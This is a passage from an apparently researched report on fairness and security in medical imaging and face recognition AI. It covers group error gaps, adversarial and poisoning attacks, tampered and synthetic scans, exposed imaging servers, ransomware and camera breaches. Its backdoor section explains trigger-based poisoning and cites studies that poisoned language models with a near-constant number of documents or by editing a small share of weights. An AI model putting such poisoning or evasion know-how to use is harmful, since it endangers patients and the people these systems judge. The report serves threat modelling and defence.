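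A model can also perform poorly for one group of patients at a hospital where it performs well on average. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections with more than 700,000 X-rays. They measured how often the models labelled ill patients as having "no finding", an error that would send them to the back of the queue in a triage system. In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, Black patients, people under 20 and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups were often missed even more frequently.

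Part of the gap may come from the labels. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Kulkarni and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter to the immediate question. If they leave out more for some patients than for others, the model's apparent errors will differ between groups even if it reads their images equally well. Groups also differ in age and in how common each disease is, which affects error rates when the same threshold is used for everyone. These factors make the size of the gap uncertain but do not fully account for it.

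Developers can reduce such gaps during training, such as by giving more weight to the group with the worst results or by making it harder for the network to infer a patient's race or sex. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that these corrections worked at the hospital that supplied the data but often failed at other hospitals. The fairest model at the first hospital was frequently not the fairest at the next. One would expect this if a correction balances the errors for one hospital's mix of patients and machines. Models that encoded less information about race, sex and age tended to stay fairer elsewhere, so developers could use that as a guide when they have no data from the new hospital.

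### Why one threshold gives unequal false match rates

Gaps between groups can be far larger in face recognition than in radiology because the match threshold sits far out in the tail of the scores for pairs of different people. There, small differences in scores between groups produce large ratios between their false match rates.

Suppose the similarity scores between different people follow a bell curve, and one group's curve lies one standard deviation higher than another's because the network separates their faces less well, often because the training data included too few of them. With a threshold 3.5 standard deviations above the lower group's average, 0.023% of comparisons in that group produce a false match, against 0.62% in the higher group, or 27 times as many. With a threshold two standard deviations above the same average, the rates are 2.3% and 16%, a ratio of seven. Raising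 the threshold therefore reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between them.

In 2019, NIST compared the false match rates of face recognition algorithms across groups of people. According to Privacy SOS, a site run by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give white men a chosen false match rate, such as 1 in 10,000, and then tested other groups at that threshold. In one-to-one comparisons, Black and Asian people had more false matches than white people, often 10 to 100 times as many.

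*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, responds that the absolute false match rates were low. Only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in a set of US mugshots, and in one of NIST's examples the rate for Black men was 0.025%. That is reassuring for unlocking a phone, but in a search against 10,000 faces, a rate of 0.025% per comparison would produce an average of 2.5 false matches for each innocent passer-by. Police searches therefore use much stricter thresholds, where the ratios between groups' false match rates tend to be largest.

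### The algorithm behind the UK police database

British police compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which accompanied a test of the algorithm published in December 2025. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

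The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. The table gives the share of the first group of searches that found the right person and of the second that returned a false match.

| Group | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.7 |
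|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm returned no false matches but missed 17% of Black men. At 0.8, it found nearly everyone but returned a false match in one in ten searches for Black women. As in the bell-curve example, the ratio of false match rates between Black and white women grows with the threshold, from about 5 at 0.7 to about 100 at 0.8. The second ratio is imprecise because it depends on very few false matches among white women, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

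In a search of this kind, a false match affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. Who is wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police search for, so the laboratory recalculated its results as if the pictures had the same mix of people as police arrests. In its arrest figures, Black women were about 1% of those arrested, but they were 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match at a threshold of 0.7. White men were 69% of arrests and 29% of wrong matches.

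Police chiefs knew of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before publication, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

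The Home Office has refused to disclose the current threshold, but says the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where the false matches for Black and Asian people appear.

### Better algorithms and worse pictures

Defenders of the technology reply that such results come from old or mediocre software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database used a 2020 version, which its maker has since updated several times. According to *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the technology, the gaps in false positives were already "undetectable" for the best search algorithms in NIST's 2019 study.

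Test results for the algorithm that the Home Office has bought as a replacement support this answer. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although with so few volunteers the difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant.

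It is doubtful that the error-free range would exist in real use, partly because the real database is about 100 times larger. In the laboratory's results, the threshold had to rise by about 480 points to cut false matches from 10% of searches to 1%. If the same pattern held, offsetting a database 100 times larger would take about 960 points, which would raise the lower end of the range from 3,052 to about 4,000 and use up the whole margin. This extrapolation is rough and assumes pictures as good as those in the test. With such pictures, errors would still be rare.

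Those pictures were very good. The photographers retook any that were blurred, and the faces measured about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police searches, however, start from CCTV, doorbell and dashcam footage. A blurred face looks less like the same person's custody photograph, so true matches score lower. The operator must then either lower the threshold into the range where the groups differ or miss more suspects. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some users of the existing system had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The best algorithms do have smaller gaps between groups, but nobody has shown that the gaps stay small on pictures like these.

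US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores and noted more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

For live recognition, the evidence on real street images is better, and the results again depend on the threshold. ID Tech Wire reports that London's system showed no significant racial gap in false alerts at 0.6, the force's minimum, but did show one at 0.58 and below. In the Corsight test on street video, the laboratory found no significant difference at a threshold of 55, but only three volunteers had any false alerts at that setting, so the test could have detected only a huge gap.

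At a threshold of 50 there were enough alerts to compare. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected a false alert for one in 1,900 passers-by overall, which is within the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests, but for about one in 375 Black women.

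## Manipulated images and corrupted training data

Unfamiliar scanners and blurred photographs cause accidental errors, but an attacker can cause a particular error deliberately by altering an image before the model processes it or by tampering with the training data. Hospitals and police forces can't defend against every attack, so they need a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they can access and what they want.

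### Who might attack

| Attacker | What they can reach | What they might want | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic employee or owner paid per procedure | The images the clinic submits | A diagnosis that an insurer will pay for | Evasion |
| An intruder in a hospital network | Scans on their way to the radiologist | A false diagnosis for one patient, or a ransom | Evasion, or tampering that also deceives the radiologist |
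| A person facing a camera | Their own appearance | To pass unrecognised or as someone else | Evasion |
| A supplier of data or pretrained weights | Training images, labels or the model itself | Hidden misbehaviour in products built on them | Poisoning |

Pretrained weights come from a network that another organisation has trained, usually on a large general collection of images. Developers then adjust them for their own task.

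The terms evasion and poisoning follow NIST's taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack interferes with its training. Both can cause an "integrity violation", in which the model gives the answers the attacker wants. Poisoning can also make a model too inaccurate to use (an "availability breakdown"), but ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal that. The taxonomy also covers privacy attacks, such as working out that a certain person's scan was in the training data, which reveals a diagnosis if all the training patients had the same rare disease.

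Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's design and weights, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A company that lets customers submit unlimited images to its model without logging them therefore makes these attacks easier.

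### Why tiny changes can have large effects

An attacker has to search for an adversarial example, the kind of subtly altered image that a model gets wrong. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, write that search as an optimisation problem. For an image x with the correct label y, and a model with weights θ, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

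maximise L(x + δ, y; θ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The limit γ keeps the change to the image small, for instance by allowing no pixel's brightness to change by more than one level out of 256. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, whereas the attacker adjusts the image to raise it and leaves the weights unchanged.

Images are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes because they contain many pixels. Suppose a model reads a million pixels, and changing any one of them by one level moves the logarithm of the model's odds of disease up or down by 0.00001. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.00001 × √1,000,000 = 0.01, which is too little to matter. If every change is chosen to push the same way, the total is 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10, which is enough to raise a score from 0.01 to above 0.99. The deliberate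 change here has 1,000 times the effect of random noise of the same size, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

Real networks do more than add up their pixels, but their components behave in nearly this way. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the generally accepted explanation. It also explains why tests on random images, even noisy ones, rarely reveal the problem.

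Medical images may be more vulnerable to manipulation than everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues found a significant difference, according to the summary in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). They suggested two causes: the fine texture of medical images, and the use of networks that were designed for everyday photographs and may be larger than the medical task needs.

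### Attacks on medical models

Finlayson and colleagues built three models, one each for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The models correctly classified 91%, 95% and 88% of unaltered images, respectively. White-box attacks with changes too small to see reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%, with average confidence in the wrong answers of 100%.

The team then used a separately trained copy of each model to design changes to the images, and tested the altered images on the original model. Accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye images, 15% for X-rays and 38% for skin photographs, so keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection. Each copy had the same design as its target, and someone attacking a commercial product could not count on having such a match. However, Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all the most successful published models in medical imaging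 were built from one of a few public networks.

They also tested visible patches that work on any image. A scanner or camera could store a digital fingerprint of every image it takes, so staff could check later whether anyone had altered the image. This would expose changes made after capture, but not a patch already in view when the camera took the picture.

Newer models that answer questions about scans have the same weakness. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested such models on eight types of medical image. Under a standard attack, the accuracy of conventionally trained models fell from 95% to about 25%. A model that the team had trained on attacked images was still 84% accurate, so this training greatly reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. That result may not hold against new attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken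 published defences, including 13 in a single study.

Attackers may not need access to the target model. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a black-box attack that transfers between medical vision-language models and works on six types of image. Its wrong diagnoses are clinically plausible, so they are harder for a doctor to catch than absurd ones.

Attackers usually can't edit a surveillance camera's image, but researchers have shown that physical objects can mislead face recognition and object detection software.

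### Tampered scans that deceive radiologists

An intruder can also change the disease a scan appears to show, misleading the radiologist as well as the model. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one network to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. They gave three radiologists 80 scans to diagnose without mentioning any tampering. Thirty scans had added tumours, 30 had real tumours removed and 20 were untouched.

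On the untouched scans, the radiologists found the real cancers in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms. On the altered scans, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings where the tumours were fake, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings where the network had removed the tumours. (The paper's introduction gives the deception rates as 99% and 94%.) They thought a third of the fake tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A lung-screening model that had won a $1 million competition did no better than the radiologists.

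Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. According to the paper's introduction, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. The results section gives 70% and 90%. Only ten scans in this round were tampered with, so neither pair of figures is precise, but the warning helped more with added tumours than with removed ones. The difference matters because an added tumour usually leads to further tests that may expose it, while a patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan may go home without further tests.

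Entirely synthetic X-rays are a newer problem. Iversen (2026), in *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*, describes a test in which 17 radiologists from six countries viewed 264 images, half of them synthetic. According to *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, they identified 41% of the fakes unprompted and 75% once they knew fakes were present. The 41% may instead be the share of radiologists who noticed any fakes, since seven of 17 is also 41%. Healthcare in Europe reports that on one set of synthetic chest X-rays, radiologists' accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% and AI models' from 52% to 89%. The radiologists' years of experience made no difference to their accuracy.

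Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own networks, but a forger can now use a general-purpose image generator. The deepfake test included images from ChatGPT. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made X-rays showing specific diseases with public models from OpenAI and Google. A fake X-ray could support a false insurance claim, but to harm a particular patient, the forger would still have to get it into that patient's record.

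### Poisoned data and backdoors

A backdoor is a shortcut planted on purpose. The attacker arranges for some training images to contain a pattern, called a trigger, and to carry the label the attacker wants. The model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. It works normally on all other images, so testing it on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

The pneumonia models that learned to recognise the hospital behaved similarly to backdoored models, though no attacker was involved. This resemblance makes backdoors hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

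An attacker appears to need only a small number of images. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the collection. In a collection of a million images, 250 would be 0.025%. They reason that a model typically goes through its training data three to five times, so it sees the 250 images 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean ones there are.

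The best evidence that poisoning takes a constant number of samples, however large the training set, comes from text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents for each, although the largest model had over 40 times as much training text as the smallest. For images, Abtahi and colleagues rely on laboratory benchmarks, many of which use everyday photographs. Their medical scenarios are hypothetical, as is their estimate that a hospital would commonly take six to 12 months to notice the poisoning. There is therefore reason to doubt that a large training set protects against poisoning, but nobody knows how many images it would take to corrupt a particular hospital product.

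A malicious supplier may be able to plant a backdoor without touching the training data or the main model. Retraining a large medical model is expensive, so a hospital may instead adapt it with a small learned add-on, called a prompt, that leaves the model's weights unchanged. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers an attacker who offers to make such prompts for customers or posts them in a public repository. A hospital could confirm that its copy of the main model was authentic and still install a backdoor with the prompt. Small changes to the weights can also corrupt a model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert false medical facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

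Defenders can search training data for groups of images that the network processes unusually, but Vassilev and colleagues report that this works best when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), there is also little detection software that hospital security teams could install.

### How realistic the attacks are

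Nearly all this evidence comes from laboratories. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attackers who use gradients to calculate the most damaging change to an input, and could not identify any. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point. Both papers are about software that detects network intrusions, where inputs are harder to alter than images.

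In a case closer to imaging, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector, which works partly from pictures of the pages, could not classify with confidence. They found 100 adversarial examples among these pages, all apparently made by people who had cropped, masked or blurred images.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and argues that many were demonstrations by academics or would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers usually attack a model on its own, whereas a criminal has to get past the whole system around it and has no reason to keep changes to the input invisible.

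Even fewer cases of poisoning have been documented. Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult to mount in practice and list three targets: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. All three kept learning from data the public sent them. Strangers cannot poison a medical device this way if its weights stay fixed after approval.

Criminals also have easier options. An intruder who can alter a scan can probably lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures for money without deceiving any model.

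Ordinary faults may well harm more patients than attackers do. Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure how often a model stays correct under random, realistic disturbances. Their smaller model was right on 91% of clean images of bowel tissue but only 40% of those with motion blur. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which over 80% of reported adverse events with these devices involved missing or faulty input data.

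These are good reasons to doubt that invisible pixel changes are a common threat, but weaker reasons to ignore attackers altogether, because people do attack image software when money depends on the result. ID.me, which checks faces for US state benefit agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, held up pictures of others or used deepfakes. Prosecutors say a New Jersey man later got past the check with wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

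Medicine also offers a financial incentive to manipulate images. One estimate put US medical fraud at as much as $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could alter images of borderline cases to get that confirmation, and a human reviewer could not say that the model was wrong. An insurer could alter images so that the model rejects the diagnosis and it avoids paying. The incentive will grow if insurers let software settle claims, because both schemes depend on it.

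The lack of known cases in hospitals is weak evidence of safety, since hospitals would probably miss an attack. Even after a warning, the radiologists in Mirsky's study correctly judged whether someone had removed a tumour from a scan only 39% of the time. Manufacturers may not be checking carefully either. Mitra and colleagues found that for over 65% of AI medical devices, the public summary described no security assessment or an inadequate one. They examined 15 devices in detail and judged that an attacker could feed false data to 11 of them, usually through known flaws in connected equipment.

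Shared components make rare attacks more serious. A dishonest clinic affects its own patients and insurers, but a backdoor in widely used pretrained weights could end up in every product built on them. In Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, a compromised supplier affects 50 to 200 institutions at once. That figure is a guess, but products do depend on a few public networks.

### Which attackers to plan for

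The best-documented attacks on recognition systems come from the people being filmed, who have avoided recognition using only masks and wigs. Police forces and border agencies should therefore measure sensitivity on volunteers who are trying to avoid recognition, as well as on staff who walk past the camera normally.

An insider seeking payment becomes a serious threat when a model's output triggers payment without anyone looking at the image. Most imaging software still advises a radiologist, so hospitals and insurers have time to prepare. They could store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture and compare new images with the patient's earlier ones, which would catch the simplest fraud, submitting someone else's scan.

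An intruder could realistically alter scans to target a prominent patient or demand a ransom. Making the model more robust would do little to help, because altered scans have deceived radiologists too. The hospital needs network security that can show a scan has not changed since it left the scanner.

There is no documented case of a supplier planting a backdoor in a medical imaging product, and it may never happen. But a hospital can't rule out a backdoor by testing on clean images, and the damage could spread widely. Buyers should at least ask where the training data, weights and any add-ons came from, and who could have changed them.

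The least plausible attacker is an outsider who makes invisible changes to a scan that a radiologist will also read. He would need access to the hospital's network, and with that access he could do more harm by simpler means. Developers can still use such changes to stress-test their models, but a hospital with a limited budget should test for blur and poor exposure first.

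## Security of imaging networks, cameras and software updates

An intruder in a hospital's network can copy patients' scans, change a setting or shut down the image archive without tampering with the model. Camera systems have the same weakness because the recognition software is only one of many programs they run.

### Where a scan and a video travel

When the woman with the suspected collapsed lung has her X-ray, the machine saves it as a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard format for medical images and the standard way for hospital machines to exchange them. Besides the pixels, the file holds her name, date of birth and record number, and sometimes clinical notes. The machine sends the file to the hospital's image archive (PACS). The archive sends a copy to the AI server, which returns a score, and a radiologist opens the X-ray in viewing software.

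Street cameras often send their video to cloud storage, usually run by the supplier, where police officers search it with a web tool.

| Component | What an intruder could read | What he could alter | What he could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine or scanner | Recent scans and patient details | Images, before any other copy exists | Scanning |
| Image archive | Years of scans | Stored scans, or the patient a scan belongs to | Access to earlier scans |
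| AI server | Scans awaiting analysis, the model's weights | The threshold, the weights or the result | Triage alerts |
| Viewer | Anything the radiologist can open | What appears on the screen | Reading |
| Camera | Live and stored video | Its direction and settings | Recording |
| Cloud store | Footage from many customers | Recordings that may become evidence | Access for every customer |
| Search tool | The watchlist and past searches | Watchlist entries and the threshold | Searches and alerts |

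Some of these changes don't involve an image. An intruder who raised the triage threshold could keep the woman's X-ray from moving up the queue. Digital fingerprints of the X-ray and the model's weights would still match. Deleting one name from a watchlist would be just as hard to detect by testing the face recognition algorithm.

### Imaging servers open to the internet

DICOM dates from when hospital networks were not connected to the internet, as Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains. The standard describes logins and encryption but makes both optional. Many servers check only the name the connecting machine gives for itself or for the server, and some accept any name.

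In October 2025, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues searched the internet for such servers (*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, 2026). They found 1,903 that accepted a connection from a stranger and supported searches. They asked each for a single patient record and checked only whether the request succeeded. It succeeded on 1,780 (94%).

In a January 2026 scan reported in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) found 3,979 systems that accepted commands without a login or encryption. Of these, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The team never requested patient data, so some of the systems may hold none. It had already discarded 2,625 apparent servers, many of them probably decoys that researchers run to observe attackers. The earlier count of 1,780 may also include some decoys, since a common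 type of decoy answers searches. But both teams checked only commonly used network ports, so they will have missed some real servers.

Outsiders look for medical imaging servers. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy for nine months and logged 3,425 DICOM requests, about an eighth of which were searches for patient records. Some requests came from well-known scanning services and others from addresses the team could not attribute.

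Altered records may be more dangerous than stolen ones. The team also found 917 servers that use HL7, a messaging standard for diagnoses, medication and other patient data, and none had a genuine login. HL7 systems mostly receive updates, so the researchers assume that a stranger could change data on almost all of them. An open DICOM server may also accept false scans, but an intruder could not use it to operate the scanner because, as Yaben and colleagues note, the protocol has no command for that.

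After Yaben and colleagues warned the owners in spring 2026, fewer than 5% of the changes they observed meaningfully reduced the danger, and even those may have been unrelated to the warnings.

### Ransomware

Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, has already kept patients from being scanned. After an attack on 19 February 2026, the University of Mississippi Medical Center closed all 35 of its clinics, cancelled chemotherapy appointments and went back to paper records, according to NHPR's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026). BeyondMachines' *University of Mississippi Medical Center Shuts Down Clinics Following Ransomware Attack* adds that the centre also cancelled imaging appointments. TechTarget's *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the clinics reopened on 2 March.

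The medical centre took every system offline until staff could check that it was safe, so even an AI tool that the attackers had never touched would have been unavailable.

In September 2026, an outage at a small Missouri hospital disrupted imaging transfers and the routing of emergency patients. A ransomware group claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed an attack, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026).

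Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. Nobody has published a count for radiology departments. Even so, ransomware is a far better documented threat to imaging than altered pixels or poisoned training data, and hospitals should give it priority in their security budgets.

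### Cameras and number-plate readers

Flock Safety sells number-plate readers and people-tracking cameras to US police forces and businesses. In December 2025, a reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone through one of its cameras, without needing a password. At least 60 cameras were open in this way, according to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*. Anyone who found them could download 30 days of video and change the settings. 404 Media reported that Flock called this an isolated configuration issue and said the video was comparable to what anyone could see from a public road. However, a passer-by could not watch the past month's recordings, such as those of children using a playground.

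In September 2026, hackers took down a Flock number-plate reader and copied its storage. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one part of the storage held an encryption key that unlocked much of the video and many of the still images, although much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. When the security researcher Jon Gaines found flaws in a Flock reader in 2025, the company replied that exploiting them required physical access and that images stayed on the device only briefly after upload. The hackers had physical access, which is easy enough to get when a camera is on a roadside pole. The amount of footage they recovered is harder to reconcile with the company's claim that images stayed on the device only briefly.

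In *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, Lee (2026) examined the copied files and found passwords or keys written into the software. If a manufacturer puts the same password or key in every camera, anyone who extracts it from one camera may be able to get into the rest.

A police force that secures its own network can still have its footage exposed through a supplier. Matt Brown bought a Motorola number-plate reader on eBay to study it, then discovered that many such readers were streaming to the open internet, according to 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool*. Biometric Update's *Verkada hack shows cameras with face biometrics capabilities* reports that hackers who broke into the camera company Verkada in 2021 reached 150,000 live feeds, including some in hospitals, jails and police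 departments.

The people in these cases watched or copied video, and none is known to have changed a face match or a watchlist. But the Flock cameras also let strangers change settings, so tampering was possible.

### What models and face templates give away

A model can also reveal information about the people whose images it was trained on. Mitra and colleagues note that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists data leakage and model inversion among the security risks. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct features of its training data.

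A simpler attack tests whether a particular scan was in the training set, because networks tend to give more confident outputs for images they were trained on. Suppose a cancer model scores above 0.99 on 60% of the cancer scans in its training set and 30% of other cancer scans. A score above 0.99 then doubles the odds that a scan was in the set, so if one local cancer patient in 100 was in it, the probability rises from 1% to about 2%. The attacker also needs the patient's scan, which would probably reveal the diagnosis anyway. An open archive is a much greater threat to privacy than such a diagnostic model. Generative models carry more risk because they can sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. Developers can add noise during training to limit how much any one patient affects the weights, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

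Stolen face data does lasting damage. A user can replace a leaked password with an unrelated one, but a new template of the same face will closely resemble the stolen template. An organisation can stop stolen templates from working on its own system by switching to another algorithm or by scrambling its templates with a replaceable secret key. The thief can still use the stolen copies with the old algorithm to recognise the same people in other photographs.

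Biometric Update's *El Salvador data breach includes selfies and ID numbers* argues that the danger of a breach depends on how the data is stored. Thieves took face photographs and identity numbers covering about 80% of El Salvador's population. The article says the stolen data would have had "no practical value" if the authorities had kept only encrypted templates, separate from the other personal data. This is true as long as the thief does not also get the key, and Flock kept a key on the same camera as the footage. Losing photographs is worse than losing templates because anyone can turn photographs into templates for any algorithm. In August 2026, the face-search company ClarityCheck left more than nine million face images open online, according to OECD's *ClarityCheck AI-Powered Face Search Service Exposes 9 Million Biometric Images* (2026).

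### Working backwards from a dangerous command

Listing the flaws in each machine does not show which ones could hurt a patient. Mitra and colleagues address this with systems theory, which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than the failure of a part. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy in which each level commands the one below and receives information back. In the triage example, IT staff set the threshold, the software sorts the queue, and the radiologist reads the films and advises the doctor.

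The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to harm in some circumstances. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it were not given, given wrongly, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon. For the triage software, one unsafe action is leaving a film in the normal queue when the patient has a collapsed lung. Its possible causes include a blurred image, another patient's name on the file, a lost connection and a changed threshold. In the security version of the method, the analyst also asks which causes an attacker could bring about, and through which connected device.

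The researchers' worked example is an app that calculates insulin doses. A false glucose reading could lead to the unsafe action, giving too much insulin, and then to the harm, dangerously low blood sugar. They used a language model to write out possible attack paths from a description of the system and a list of known flaws.

The study drew on the FDA's databases of recalls and adverse events and on two public lists of security flaws. It found more than 1,460 adverse events involving AI devices from 2015 to 2024, of which about 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries. The most frequent problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports, and another 103 reports concerned missed findings. In one recall, software faults in 828 CT scanners could have produced false detail or wrong orientation labels. These figures are not evidence of an attack, but the study also found recalls over security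 flaws in insulin pumps, including one that affected more than 90,000 users. Among 140 older records of flaws in medical devices, the common faults were ordinary ones such as badly managed passwords and weak access control.

The method is good at exposing risks like the changed threshold, which tests of the model would miss, but less useful for judging how likely those risks are. Adverse event reports are incomplete and rarely establish a cause, and the language model lists attack paths whether or not the device already blocks them. An analyst has to discard the paths that would not work, and the researchers do not say how many that would be.

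### Signed updates and other protections

Every connected device needs updates to fix flaws, but an attacker who can get it to install a fake update controls it. Makers prevent this with a digital signature. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the update. Changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. For an AI product, the signature should cover the weights and default threshold as well as the program code. The device should also refuse old signed versions, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. A valid signature shows where an update came from, but the update may still make the model worse.

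A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the outside code in a product. In Yaben and colleagues' scan, 1,477 of the exposed systems used the same free DICOM library, and about 700 of these ran versions with a serious flaw that had been public since 2022. A hospital can't tell whether such a flaw affects its AI server unless it knows what software the server contains.

Access control would have closed most of the vulnerabilities described above. Each archive, camera and AI server should require a login, give users only the access their jobs require, and accept connections from the open internet only when necessary. Logs should record who viewed or changed a scan, threshold or watchlist, and staff should store them on a separate machine so that an intruder cannot erase them. Manufacturers also need a published way for researchers to report flaws, and someone to act on the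 reports.

Hospitals should also plan for network outages. Scanners should be able to store images locally, and radiologists should be able to read urgent films at the machine. The triage software must mark every film it has not analysed. Otherwise, those films look the same as ones the model classified as normal.

### The duties now in force

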